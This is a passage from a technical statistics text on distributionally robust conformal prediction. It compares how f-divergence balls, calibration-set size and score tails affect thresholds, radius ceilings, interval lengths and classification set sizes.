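The formula is correct only when ρ equals α. A share of exactly 1−α then remains between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 1 covers just enough. When ρ is above α, the example is correct and the worst-case quantile is infinite. The rest of the paper is unaffected, because Aolaritei and colleagues later assume a radius below α.

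The formula would hold under one further assumption, that the ball contains only distributions that put no probability on new outcomes. No distribution in the ball could then extend beyond the top of the calibration distribution, and a threshold there would cover everything. Ai and Ren build this assumption into their definition of the divergence. Aolaritei and colleagues do not make it for their ball, and they present this as an advantage over f-divergences, which they describe as limited to shifts without new outcomes. That description is correct for KL and chi-squared but not for total variation or squared Hellinger.

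Even with the assumption, the user does not know the largest possible score. A new score from the same distribution exceeds the largest of the n calibration scores with probability 1/(n+1), and a shift can raise that probability without creating any new outcomes. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe this problem for data-driven decisions in general. An f-divergence ball around the empirical distribution cannot contain a continuous true distribution unless it contains every distribution. They combine KL with a distance that lets probability move to nearby values, so that the ball includes distributions with probability outside the observed points.

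### The radius ceiling for n

For KL and chi-squared, then, a trivial set always results from too few calibration points. The robust threshold is the score at rank ⌈(n+1)β⌉, and this rank exists only if (n+1)β ≤ n. Rearranged, the condition is

n ≥ β/(1−β)

or equivalently m ≥ 1/(n+1). Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization*, state it as an explicit assumption of robust conformal prediction. With β = 0.9 it gives the nine points that the ordinary method needs for a 90% target.

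The same condition, read the other way, gives the largest radius that a calibration set of size n can support. Putting β = n/(n+1) into the two-outcome equation gives the radius ceiling for n:

ρ_n = (n/(n+1)) f( (1−α)(n+1)/n ) + (1/(n+1)) f( α(n+1) )

To break the guarantee at the largest calibration score, an adversary has to raise the probability of exceeding that score from an average of 1/(n+1) to α, a factor of α(n+1). With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, this factor is about 100. The ceiling is the smallest value of the chosen divergence that allows such an increase.

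For chi-squared, the left-hand side of the two-outcome equation is (β − (1−α))²/(β(1−β)). With β = n/(n+1), the numerator becomes (nα − (1−α))²/(n+1)² and the denominator n/(n+1)², so

ρ_n = (nα − (1−α))² / n

For KL, substituting t ln t gives

ρ_n = (1−α) ln( (1−α)(n+1)/n ) + α ln( α(n+1) )

For total variation the ceiling is simply α − 1/(n+1). At a 90% target the values are:

| Calibration points n | Chi-squared | KL | Squared Hellinger | Total variation |
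|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.145 | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 0.367 | 0.084 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 99.8 | 0.596 | 0.096 | 0.100 |

The columns use different scales, so only changes within a column are comparable. For large n, the chi-squared ceiling is close to nα², so it grows in proportion to the calibration set. The KL ceiling grows with the logarithm of n, so ten times more data adds about α ln 10, or 0.23 nats. The total variation and squared Hellinger ceilings converge to their critical radii. With 100 calibration points, the total variation ceiling is nearly at its critical radius, but the squared Hellinger ceiling is less than halfway there, so the size of the calibration set matters for squared Hellinger even at radii well below the critical one.

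It is often more useful to fix the radius and calculate how many calibration points are needed to avoid trivial sets. Under chi-squared, a 90% guarantee needs 118 points at a radius of 1 and 1,018 at a radius of 10. Under KL, it needs about 3,800 points at a radius of 0.5, about 570,000 at a radius of 1 and about 12.5 billion at a radius of 2. A KL radius of 2 will therefore give trivial sets with any calibration set one could collect, even though the number looks moderate.

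A stricter target lowers the ceiling further. With 1,000 points, the KL ceiling is 0.367 at a 90% target, 0.148 at 95% and 0.014 at 99%. Increasing the data to 10,000 points raises the 99% ceiling only to 0.036. The chi-squared ceilings for 1,000 points at the same three targets are 9.8, 2.4 and 0.08.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the usual advice on calibration set size. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* concludes that 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes. That advice concerns how much coverage varies from one calibration set to the next, and with 1,000 points and a 90% target the standard deviation is only about one percentage point. Under KL with 1,000 points, the ceiling of 0.367 is enough to cover a test set drawn from any part of the calibration distribution that makes up at least 69% of it.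 A smaller part may lie outside the ball, and a radius large enough to include it makes every prediction set trivial. Radii above this ceiling also help explain why KL-robust intervals in Ai and Ren's simulations are often infinite.

Coverage also varies more between calibration sets near the ceiling. The full guarantee is an average over calibration sets, and at the ceiling the threshold is the largest calibration score. With 1,000 scores, about 0.1% of the calibration distribution lies above the largest on average, but in about one calibration set in 20 the share is more than 0.3%. The worst-case miss rate for those sets is at least 13% at the KL ceiling and at least 17% at the chi-squared ceiling, instead of 10%. A user with only one calibration set may therefore prefer a radius some way below the ceiling.

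### A robot example, and where to measure the divergence

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to a simulated robot that must end up inside a circle around a target after five steps, with probability at least 90%. Random noise disturbs the robot at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the calibration data and 0.013 in the test data. They set the KL radius to 0.079, choose the controls with 60 samples and calibrate with 200 more. The level is then 97.9%, which requires at least 46 points, so both sample sizes are large enough. The threshold is the 197th of the 200 calibration scores. Over 100 repetitions, the robust bound held 96% of the time and the ordinary bound 80%.

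The radius of 0.079 looks small for this shift, though. The standard formula for normal distributions gives a KL divergence of 0.083 for a single noise coordinate. The noise has 20 coordinates, four at each of five steps, and if they are independent, their divergences sum to about 1.65. The ceiling on the radius for 200 points is 0.21, so a ball of radius 1.65 around the noise distribution would make the bound infinite.

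For the same shift and the same 200 points, the user can obtain a finite threshold by measuring the divergence closer to the score. The score depends only on the robot's final position, which has two coordinates, so its divergence is at most 0.165, below the ceiling for 200 points. The level becomes 99.2% and the threshold is the largest of the 200 scores. The 60 samples used to choose the controls would no longer meet the condition, since their ceiling is 0.10, but this does not affect the final bound, which uses the separate calibration set.

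### What the software returns beyond the ceiling

Three versions of the robust threshold are in use. They differ little below the ceiling and a great deal above it.

Cauchois and colleagues first define a plug-in version, which treats the n calibration scores as if they were the whole calibration distribution and takes the score at rank ⌈nβ⌉. Since β is at most one, the rank is at most n, so the threshold is always finite. Their Theorem 1 gives its coverage when the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution and the test score is independent of them. If ρ* is the true divergence of the test distribution, then

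coverage ≥ g_ρ*( ⌈nβ⌉ / (n+1) )

where the subscript means that g is computed for a ball of radius ρ*. The argument has two steps. For a given calibration set, suppose that a share F of the calibration distribution lies at or below the threshold. The coverage on the test distribution is then at least g_ρ*(F), by the definition of g. Averaged over calibration sets, F is at least ⌈nβ⌉/(n+1), by the same ranking argument as in the ordinary method. Because g is increasing and convex, the average of g_ρ*(F) is at least g_ρ* of the average.

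Beyond the ceiling, the threshold is the largest calibration score and the guarantee is g_ρ*(n/(n+1)). For KL with a radius of 1 and 1,000 calibration points, the guarantee is 78%, below the requested 90%. At the same radius, it is 64% with 100 points and 84% with 10,000. With 1,000 points, it is 87% for a radius of 0.5 and 61% for a radius of 2. The guarantee depends on the true divergence, so with 1,000 points the same threshold guarantees 96% if that divergence is only 0.1.

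Two corollaries follow in the same paper. Corollary 2.1 assumes that the true divergence is at most ρ and simplifies the bound to

coverage ≥ 1 − α − c/(n+1), with c = β g′(β)

This replaces the curve g by its tangent at β. Since g is convex, the tangent lies below the curve, and far below it at high levels. For KL at a radius of 1, c is about 5,100, so with 1,000 points the subtracted term is about 5 and the bound is negative. It becomes positive only when n passes about 5,700. Theorem 1 is no harder to compute and gives a bound of 78%, so it is the better choice whenever the level is close to one.

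The corrected version, in Corollary 2.2, restores the full 1−α by running the plug-in method with a smaller α:

α_n = 1 − g( (1 + 1/n) β )

This replaces rank ⌈nβ⌉ with ⌈(n+1)β⌉. Beyond the ceiling, (1 + 1/n)β is greater than one. Coverage levels cannot exceed one, so g is undefined there and the corollary gives no threshold. Cauchois and colleagues do not state this condition beside the corollary, but Zhao and colleagues do when they restate it.

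The omission can cause a silent failure in code. A programmer may clip a level above one to one to stop the program from crashing. For KL, g(1) is 1, so α_n becomes zero, and the program computes a threshold that gives 100% coverage over the ball. That threshold is the largest calibration score, because a KL ball around the n observed scores contains only distributions on those scores. The program has then reverted to the plug-in version, with its 78% guarantee, while the documentation still states 90%.

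Ai and Ren use a third version, which adds a score of infinity to the calibration scores and takes the β quantile of the enlarged set. With equal weights this is again the score at rank ⌈(n+1)β⌉, but rank n+1 now exists and its score is infinite. Beyond the ceiling the method returns an infinite interval, or every label for a classifier. Coverage is then 100%, so the guarantee holds, but the set is uninformative.

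With 1,000 calibration points, a 90% target and KL, the three versions compare as follows:

| KL radius | Plug-in | Corrected | Extra score at infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 984th score, at least 89.9% | 985th score, at least 90% | 985th score, at least 90% |
| 0.3 | 999th score, just under 90% | 1,000th score, at least 90% | 1,000th score, at least 90% |
| 1 | 1,000th score, at least 78% | no threshold | infinite interval, 100% |

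Aolaritei and colleagues derive a corrected level directly for total variation. It amounts to using rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α+ρ)⌉ + 1, one higher than necessary, which lowers the largest usable radius from α − 1/(n+1) to α − 2/(n+1). With 100 calibration points and a 90% target, that radius falls from 0.090 to 0.080. With 1,000 points the difference is negligible.

Ai and Ren's version also reweights the calibration points to correct for a change in the inputs, and this makes the ceiling different for each new input. Let w(x) be the estimated ratio of how common input x is in the test data to how common it is in the calibration data. The extra score at infinity then has the weight

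p(x) = w(x) / ( w(x) + sum of the calibration weights )

The interval is infinite when β > 1 − p(x). For an input with average weight, the effective size of the calibration set is its full size. With 1,000 calibration points, an input with ten times the average weight has p(x) = 10/1010 = 1/101, the same as with 100 unweighted points. Its KL ceiling is 0.145, compared with 0.367 for an input with average weight. At a KL radius of 0.2, the method would give an infinite interval for the first input and a finite interval for the second. As the radius grows, intervals therefore become infinite first for inputs that are much more common after the shift.

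Of the three, the version with the score at infinity is the safest default, because a user cannot overlook an infinite interval. The plug-in version can still be useful beyond the ceiling if the user reports the guarantee it has. For example, the largest of 1,000 scores is an exact robust threshold for a KL radius of 1 at a coverage target of 78%, and a decision-maker may well prefer a valid 78% guarantee to an interval that contains every number. Otherwise, the user can justify a smaller radius or collect more data, which works well for chi-squared but poorly for KL. Clipping the level to one and still claiming 90% coverage is the only option that has no justification.

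## What the same shift costs under different divergences

The same radius allows different shifts under different divergences. To compare divergences fairly, the user picks one shift, computes its size under each divergence, uses that size as the divergence's radius, and compares the resulting levels. The ranking depends on the shift and can reverse completely from one shift to another.

### An unknown half of the calibration population

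Suppose that all future photographs will come from one half of the calibration population, and the user does not know which half. It could be the photographs taken at night, or those from one of two equally common cameras. Every outcome in that half becomes twice as common and every other outcome disappears, so the likelihood ratio t is 2 or 0. With a 90% target, the five measures give these results:

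| Measure | Size of the shift | Remaining miss rate m | Calibration points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio bound | 2 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.0085 | 118 |
| KL | 0.693 | 0.000038 | about 26,400 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.586 | 0 (trivial set) | no number is enough |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0 (trivial set) | no number is enough |

The likelihood-ratio bound is tight here. If 5% of the calibration population scores above the threshold, then in the worst case all of those photographs are in the half the user will meet, where they make up 10%. No half can have a larger share, and a lower threshold would fail for the worst half.

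The other levels are higher than this shift requires. Coverage on the worst half is 98.3% with the chi-squared threshold and 99.99% with the KL threshold, although the target is 90%.

The gap widens as the part of the population shrinks. For an unknown part with share s, the likelihood-ratio bound leaves a miss rate of αs. Substituting ln(1/s) into the large-radius formula for KL gives

m ≈ α (1−α)^((1−α)/α) s^(1/α)

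which at α = 0.1 is about 0.039 s¹⁰. Going from a half to a quarter therefore divides the remaining miss rate by 2 under the likelihood-ratio bound, by 2.7 under chi-squared and by about 1,000 under KL.

Software that accepts likelihood-ratio bounds may not reproduce the figure of 0.05. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) builds conformal sets from lower and upper bounds on the ratio, derived from limits on hidden confounding. For each candidate threshold, its main procedure weights scores above the threshold by the upper bound and the rest by the lower bound. With bounds of ½ and 2, a 90% target requires a level of 97.3% and 36 calibration points.

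That level is higher than 95% because the procedure does not require the weights to average to one, even though the likelihood ratios of a real distribution must. In the half-population example, the lower bound is zero, so the scores below the threshold get no weight and the set is always trivial. Their second procedure, which gives a guarantee for the particular calibration set, uses the averaging constraint and avoids the problem.

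### The least favourable distribution

The order of the table follows from how much the least favourable distribution multiplies the frequency of every score above the threshold. The factor is α/m, which in this example is 2 for the likelihood-ratio bound, about 12 for chi-squared and about 2,600 for KL.

A ball contains shifts far more severe than the one used to set its radius. A KL ball chosen to protect against the doubling also contains a shift in which photographs that were 1 in 26,000 become 1 in 10, and the threshold has to allow for that shift too.

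The original shift has a chi-squared divergence of 1, half from outcomes whose probability doubles and half from outcomes that disappear. The least favourable distribution has the same divergence, but only 0.008 of it comes from lowering the probability of scores below the threshold by about 9%. The other 0.992 comes from multiplying the probability of the top 0.85% of scores by 12.

KL penalizes such an extreme change to a few scores even less. Multiplying the probability of the top scores by 2,600 contributes α ln(α/m), which is 0.79, and reducing the probability of the rest contributes −0.09. The total is the radius, 0.69.

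Total variation and squared Hellinger fail for a different reason. The test data here are half of the calibration population. Because both measures are symmetric, a ball that contains this shift also contains its reverse, in which the calibration data are half of the test population and the other half is entirely new. No finite threshold can therefore guarantee more than 50% coverage. If the test data come from an unknown part with share s of the calibration population, the same argument limits the guarantee to s. With a 90% target, these two measures give useful sets only if the part makes up more than 90% of the population.

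The same looseness appears when an attacker alters an input slightly. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) point out in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* that replacing the set of possible alterations with a divergence ball gives a valid but looser bound for most divergences, including KL. At best, with hockey-stick divergences, the ball recovers an older bound that is still looser than theirs. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) had already reported looser results from this kind of relaxation when the method adds Laplace noise to the input.

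### Inequalities between the divergences

The order of the first three rows holds for every part of the population, because their balls are nested. Let P be the test distribution. The average of t over the test data equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, and it cannot exceed the largest ratio Γ:

1 + χ² = E_P[t] ≤ Γ

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, uses this relation to compare the two measures. KL is the average of ln t over the test data. The logarithm is concave, so the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

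KL = E_P[ln t] ≤ ln E_P[t] = ln(1 + χ²)

Every shift with a likelihood ratio of at most 2 has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1, and every shift with a chi-squared divergence of at most 1 has a KL divergence of at most ln 2. The three balls are therefore nested, with the KL ball the largest, and a larger ball never lowers the level. The half-population shift lies on the edge of all three because its likelihood ratio is 2 for every outcome in the test data, so its chi-squared divergence is exactly 1 and its KL divergence is exactly ln 2.

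Squared Hellinger distance is at most 2 − 2exp(−KL/2), so the squared Hellinger ball of radius 0.586 contains the KL ball. Total variation distance is at most ½√χ², so the total variation ball of radius 0.5 contains the chi-squared ball.

Pinsker's inequality links KL to total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance of the half-population shift by 0.589, somewhat above the true 0.5. Using it to convert a KL radius into a total variation radius makes the level simple to compute, but can make the prediction sets much larger. For example, a KL radius of 0.02 becomes a total variation radius of 0.1, which makes every 90% set trivial, whereas using the KL radius directly gives a level of 94.9%.

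None of these inequalities can be reversed. A shift with a total variation of 0.01 can have infinite KL divergence, so a user who knows only a total variation radius cannot derive a KL or chi-squared radius.

A user who is confident of radii for several f-divergences can use them all. Among shifts that reduce coverage to a given value, the one that rescales the probability on each side of the threshold by a constant factor has the smallest size under every f-divergence. If any of the balls excludes that shift, the threshold is safe. The correct level for a distribution that lies in all the balls is therefore the lowest of their separate levels.

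### A rare group that becomes 21 times as common

The likelihood-ratio bound does badly when a shift is extreme but affects few outcomes. Pournaderi's running example is a group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population. The test data consist of 99% ordinary data and an extra 1% from this group. The likelihood ratio is 21 inside the group and 0.99 outside it. With a 90% target, the same five measures now give:

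| Measure | Size of the shift | Remaining miss rate m | Calibration points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio bound | 21 | 0.48% | 209 |
| Chi-squared | 0.20 | 2.7% | 36 |
| KL | 0.022 | 4.9% | 20 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0064 | 5.7% | 17 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 9.0% | 11 |

The divergences rank in the opposite order from the case of an unknown half. If a user knows how much the group grows but not how its members score, the best possible answer is 9.1%, so total variation is nearly exact.

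The likelihood-ratio bound is overly conservative because it allows every outcome above the threshold to become 21 times as common, while the actual shift makes only 0.05% of the population that much more common. The bound depends on the size of the largest change but not on how much of the population it affects, whereas total variation measures how much probability moves but not how concentrated the move is.

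If the rare group were absent from the calibration data, the likelihood ratio, chi-squared and KL would all be infinite, but total variation would still be 0.01 and leave a miss rate of 9%.

Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, make a similar case in causal inference, where researchers ask how far a hidden factor could distort a comparison of treated and untreated people. In their example, the hidden factor U follows a standard normal distribution and affects the chance of treatment through a logistic curve. In the simplest version, the likelihood ratio between untreated and treated people is exp(−U), which is unbounded. A bound on this ratio therefore gives no informative result, even though very large ratios are rare.

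The paper reports a KL divergence of about 0.2 between the two groups, but the integral it gives evaluates to about 0.41. At a 90% target, a nontrivial prediction set requires about 1,550 calibration points for a KL radius of 0.41, compared with 181 for a radius of 0.2. The larger number is still feasible in many applications.

The largest ratio is also a poor guide when the user knows the shift. Weighting the calibration points then corrects for the shift, leaving only the error in estimating the threshold from the weighted data. In the rare-group example with a 95% target, n calibration points count as about n/5.2 unweighted ones under Pournaderi's bounds. The 5.2 is the average likelihood ratio over the 5% of the test data where the ratio is largest. Under bounds based on the maximum ratio, the same points would count as n/21.

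### Combining a ratio bound with a small exception

Real shifts can have both features. Suppose the future photographs come from an unknown half of the population, except for up to 1% that could be anything. That 1% can make the likelihood ratio, chi-squared and KL infinite, and the restriction to half the population makes the total variation and Hellinger sets trivial, so none of the five measures gives a useful set.

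A hockey-stick divergence handles this case. It uses f(t) = max(t − Γ, 0), so it ignores ratios up to Γ and averages only the excess. In the two-outcome equation, the ratio below the threshold is less than one and contributes nothing. If the excess is at most ε, the equation becomes α − Γm = ε, which gives

m = (α − ε)/Γ

This reduces to the likelihood-ratio bound when ε = 0 and to the total variation bound when Γ = 1. For the half with a 1% exception, Γ is 2 and ε is 0.01, so m is 0.045 and 22 calibration points are enough. The user has to supply two numbers instead of one, but both are easy to interpret. Γ is the largest factor by which ordinary outcomes may become more common, and ε is the largest fraction of the test data that may break that limit.

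Zargarbashi and colleagues note that hockey-stick divergences are generally harder to estimate. This is a serious drawback if the values must be estimated from data, but not if they come from knowledge of the application.

### Radii measured on inputs and on scores

All the shift sizes so far measure the change in the joint distribution of photographs and labels. The threshold depends only on the scores. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the score distributions is never larger than the divergence between the joint distributions, and it is often much smaller. A user who measures the radius on inputs and labels therefore adds to the caution that already comes from guarding against every distribution in the ball.

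The inequality holds because the likelihood ratio of a score is the average of the likelihood ratios of the photographs with that score. Since f is convex, applying f to this average gives a value no larger than averaging f over the individual ratios.

Suppose the half in the half-population example is somewhat harder than the rest. It makes up 75% of the photographs in the top tenth of scores and 47% of the others, spread evenly within each range. Photographs in this half have a ratio of 2 and the rest have a ratio of 0, so the average ratio is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 in the top tenth and 0.94 in the other nine tenths. The miss rate at the ordinary threshold therefore rises from 10% to 15%. The next table gives the radius measured on photographs and on scores, and the remaining miss rate for each at a 90% target.

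| Measure | Radius on photographs | Resulting m | Radius on scores | Resulting m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio bound | 2 | 5% | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.85% | 0.028 | 6.0% |
| KL | 0.693 | 0.0038% | 0.012 | 6.0% |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.586 | trivial | 0.0058 | 5.9% |
| Total variation | 0.5 | trivial | 0.05 | 5.0% |

When the shift is measured on photographs, the choice of divergence determines whether the prediction set is useful. When it is measured on scores, all five divergences give levels between 93.3% and 95%, and at most 19 calibration points are needed for a nontrivial set. The exact calculation for this shift gives a miss rate of 6.7%, which corresponds to a level of 93.3%.

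Measuring the shift on scores instead of photographs reduces the chi-squared radius by a factor of 36 and the KL radius by a factor of 57. If the half had nothing to do with difficulty, the distribution of scores would not change and the ordinary 90% threshold would be correct. High-dimensional inputs can widen the gap, because every coordinate that shifts adds to the divergence whether or not it affects the score, as in the robot example.

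The radius on scores is hard to find because computing a nonconformity score for the true label requires that label, and a user in a new environment may have few labels or none. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by a total variation distance, but calls estimating that distance impractical without the two densities. It therefore develops alternative bounds from optimal transport, the theory behind Wasserstein distance. *When Environments Shift* suggests estimating the distance from a few runs in the new environment or, if there are none, pooling data from the most similar environments already seen.

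Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius without test data by looking for difficult regions inside the calibration data. Their procedure considers slabs, the regions between two parallel planes in the input space, that contain at least a chosen share of the data. It samples many directions for the planes and finds the lowest threshold that, in most of those directions, covers every such slab at the target rate. It then chooses the largest radius whose robust threshold is no higher than that one.

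With a minimum share of one half, this is a version of the half-population problem in which the half must be a slab. Suppose the procedure returns a threshold at the 93.3% level as sufficient. The corresponding radius is 0.018 under chi-squared, 0.0078 under KL and 0.033 under total variation. All three radii give the same threshold, so the choice of divergence does not change the prediction sets, only which other shifts they protect against.

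These radii are far below 1, 0.693 and 0.5 because they reflect how much harder the worst slab is, not how much of the population disappears. Using these smaller radii relies on the future data resembling some slab of the calibration data. Coverage can fall further than it does on any slab if the future data are a half of the population that mixes hard photographs from many regions, or if the way labels depend on inputs changes.

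## From inflated level to set size

The same inflated level can produce very different prediction sets, because the scores near the top of the calibration distribution determine how much the sets grow. Raising the level from 90% to 99.15% can lengthen an interval by a tenth or expand a one-label set to most of the label space.

### Interval length and the tail of the residuals

When the score is the absolute residual, the interval extends from the prediction by the threshold in both directions, so its length is twice the β-quantile of the absolute residual. Dividing this length by that of the ordinary 90% interval gives the factor by which robustness lengthens the interval. The units and the model's overall accuracy cancel in this ratio.

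The half-population example gave levels of 95% under the likelihood-ratio bound, 99.15% under chi-squared and 99.996% under KL. The ratios below are calculations from exact distributions, not measurements:

| Absolute residuals | β = 95% | β = 99.15% | β = 99.996% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and a maximum | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Gaussian | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Exponential | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
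| Power law with index 2 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 51 |

In the last row, the probability that a residual exceeds s falls as 1/s². A KL ball that makes the interval 2.5 times as long with Gaussian errors makes it 51 times as long with these residuals.

One formula covers all four rows. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, approximate the top of the score distribution by a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for exceedances over a high threshold. Starting from the 90% quantile, their formula puts the extra threshold at

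(σ/ξ) · [ (α/m)^ξ − 1 ]

where σ is a scale and ξ describes the tail. A negative ξ means that the scores have a maximum, a positive ξ gives a power law with index 1/ξ, and for ξ = 0 the expression becomes σ ln(α/m). The formula is exact for the uniform, exponential and power-law rows and approximate for the Gaussian one, whose ξ is zero only in the limit.

The divergence affects set size only through the ratio α/m, which is 2, about 12 and about 2,600 in the example. Set size depends on the square root of this ratio under a power-law tail with index 2, and on its logarithm under an exponential tail.

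Combined with the large-radius formulas, this implies that with exponential residuals and a 90% target, every extra 0.1 of KL radius adds one σ to the threshold, while under chi-squared, doubling the radius adds 0.7σ. With a power law of index 2, every extra 0.1 of KL radius multiplies the length by about 1.65, so increasing the radius from 0.693 to 1 raises the ratio from 51 to about 240.

The level affects set size differently under other scores. In conformalised quantile regression, the model predicts a lower and an upper quantile, and the method moves both ends outwards by the threshold. Only that margin grows with the level, so the interval widens proportionally less when the model's quantiles are good.

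### Thresholds at the edge of the data

Near the radius ceiling, the threshold is the largest calibration score, which varies widely between calibration sets when the scores have heavy tails. With 1,000 points and power-law residuals of index 2, the 90th percentile of the largest score across calibration sets is 4.7 times the 10th percentile. The ratio is 1.5 for exponential residuals and 1.3 for Gaussian ones. In the power-law case, two users who draw separate calibration sets from the same source and use the same radius could report interval lengths that differ by a factor of about five.

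Pasche and colleagues developed their method for levels above the ceiling, where the ordinary method returns an infinite interval. They fit the tail to the top 5% of scores and take the upper end of a confidence interval for the required quantile. They ran simulations with heavy-tailed noise, whose tail index varied between 3 and 10, using 1,000 to 10,000 calibration points and levels from 99.9% to 99.999%. Given the true conditional quantiles as base predictions, the most cautious version reached its target in every setting, while a plain fitted quantile often fell short with small calibration sets and high levels. In the worst case, at 1,000 points, the cautious version had numerical problems in 85% of repetitions.

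A user can run this method at level β. Average coverage of β on the calibration distribution is enough for coverage of 1−α across the ball, by the same convexity argument as for the plug-in version. The interval would be finite beyond the ceiling, but the guarantee would depend on the fitted tail.

How much an error in the tail reduces coverage depends on the divergence. Suppose the fitted threshold leaves twice the intended share of scores above it. In the half-population example, worst-case coverage then falls from 90% to 80% under the likelihood-ratio bound, 85.4% under chi-squared and 89.1% under KL. Extrapolation errors therefore reduce coverage least under KL, which is also where users most need to extrapolate.

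### A model that is wrong by degrees

Tail shape determines the ratio of robust to ordinary interval length, and the model's accuracy determines the ordinary length. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a poorly fitting model necessarily produces wide intervals, even though its coverage stays close to the target.

Cauchois and colleagues tested both effects together in a simulation. The outcome is a linear function of ten standard normal inputs plus standard normal noise, with coefficient vector θ₀. The score is a squared residual computed with a different vector,

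θ_t = √(1−t²) θ₀ + t θ₁

where θ₁ is perpendicular to θ₀. At t = 0 the model is correct and at t = 1 it is entirely misspecified. They calibrated on 5,000 points and tested on 5,000 more in which the mean of the first input had moved from 0 to 2. The target was 95%, the ball was chi-squared, and they averaged over 20 runs. They set the radius with their slab procedure, using 5,000 random directions and slabs holding at least a third of the data.

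At t = 0, both methods had about 95% coverage, and the robust intervals were only slightly longer than the ordinary ones. As t rose, both methods' intervals lengthened. The ordinary method's coverage fell substantially, while the robust intervals kept their coverage over a fairly wide range of t.

The calibration residual is Gaussian with variance 3 − 2√(1−t²), so the length of the ordinary interval should grow from 3.92 at t = 0 to 6.79 at t = 1. If one of the two vectors points along the shifted input, the residual's mean at t = 1 moves by 2, and the coverage of the 6.79 interval drops to 79%. Restoring 95% coverage on the shifted data takes a length of 9.7, which is 1.4 times as long and corresponds to a level of 99.5%. The chi-squared radius that gives this level is 0.40.

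The input shift has a chi-squared divergence of 53.6. With that value as the radius, the formula requires more than 21,000 calibration points for a finite interval, but only 5,000 are available. At t = 0, however, the shift does not change the score distribution, because the correct model's residual is pure noise wherever the inputs lie. The good result at t = 0 is therefore due in large part to estimating the radius from scores.

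Cauchois and colleagues also report that, at equal length, the robust intervals covered more often than the ordinary ones. The threshold cannot explain this difference, because two methods that apply the same threshold to the same score produce identical sets, as *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. Here, two intervals of equal length at the same t are the same interval. The comparison must therefore be pairing a robust interval from a better model with an ordinary interval from a worse one.

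### Why classification sets can jump

The size of a classification set depends on the scores of the true labels, which determine the threshold, and on how many of the other labels score below it. *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023) uses the same two score distributions in its formula for the average size. Inflating the level moves the threshold to a higher quantile of the true-label scores, and the set can jump in size if the threshold reaches a range where many of the other labels' scores lie.

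Take a classifier with 100 labels and the score one minus the predicted probability. It gives a new photograph's leading label a probability of 0.90, the next 0.06 and the third 0.01. The other 97 share the remaining 0.03, and 57 of them have at least 0.0002 each. The calibration set has 1,000 photographs, of which 20 carry a random label through a clerical mistake. The other 980 score at most 0.995, while the 20 wrong labels all score above 0.999, because the classifier gives a random label almost no probability. The balls of the half-population example then give these sets:

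| Ball | Rank of threshold | Threshold | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary 90%) | 901 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio at most 2 | 951 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 993 | 0.9998 | 60 |
| KL, radius 0.693 | above 1,000 | infinite | 100 |

Between the second row and the third, the threshold moves from the scores of correctly labelled photographs to those of mislabelled ones. It rises by only 0.04, but this adds most of the wrong labels to the prediction set, because nearly all of the improbable labels score between 0.99 and 1. A maximum score limits how much robustness can widen the interval in regression, but it helps less in classification, where most wrong labels score close to the maximum.

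Rescaling the score does not make the sets smaller. Using the negative logarithm of the probability, which has no upper limit, changes the threshold from 0.9998 to 8.5 but leaves every set the same.

### Sets that are trivial in practice

The size of the jump follows from a short calculation. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, suppose that a share ε of calibration labels is random. The calibration scores are then a mixture of scores of correct labels and scores of random ones. A random label falls in the prediction set with probability equal to the average set size divided by the number of labels K. At the threshold for level β, this gives

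β = (1−ε) × (coverage of correct labels) + ε × (average size / K)

Coverage of correct labels is at most 1. Rearranging therefore gives a lower bound:

average size / K ≥ 1 − m/ε

When the remaining miss rate m is below ε, prediction sets must contain, on average, a fixed share of the label space, no matter how good the classifier is.

Penso and colleagues' experiments agree closely with the bound, although they use the ordinary method with no divergence ball. They randomised 20% of the calibration labels and kept a 90% target, so the bound is half the labels. Averaged over 1,000 random splits, the sets held 5.1 of 10 labels on CIFAR-10, 50 of 100 on CIFAR-100 and 501 of 1,000 on ImageNet. With clean labels and the same score, they averaged 2.0 labels on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on ImageNet. A better classifier did not prevent this increase. With a vision transformer, the ImageNet sets averaged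 1.5 labels under clean calibration and 504 under noisy calibration. Coverage of the correct labels was about 99.9%. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) also finds that noisy calibration labels typically lead to overcoverage.

Inflation produces the same effect from much less noise. With 1% random labels and 1,000 classes, the KL level of 99.996% means that prediction sets must contain at least 996 labels on average. This holds even though the level is below one and a calibration set of 30,000 points would satisfy the condition from the previous sections. More calibration data would not lower this bound, which depends on m and ε but not on n.

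One can turn the bound into a practical counterpart of the critical radius. The table gives the radius at which, for a 90% target, the average set must hold at least half of all labels:

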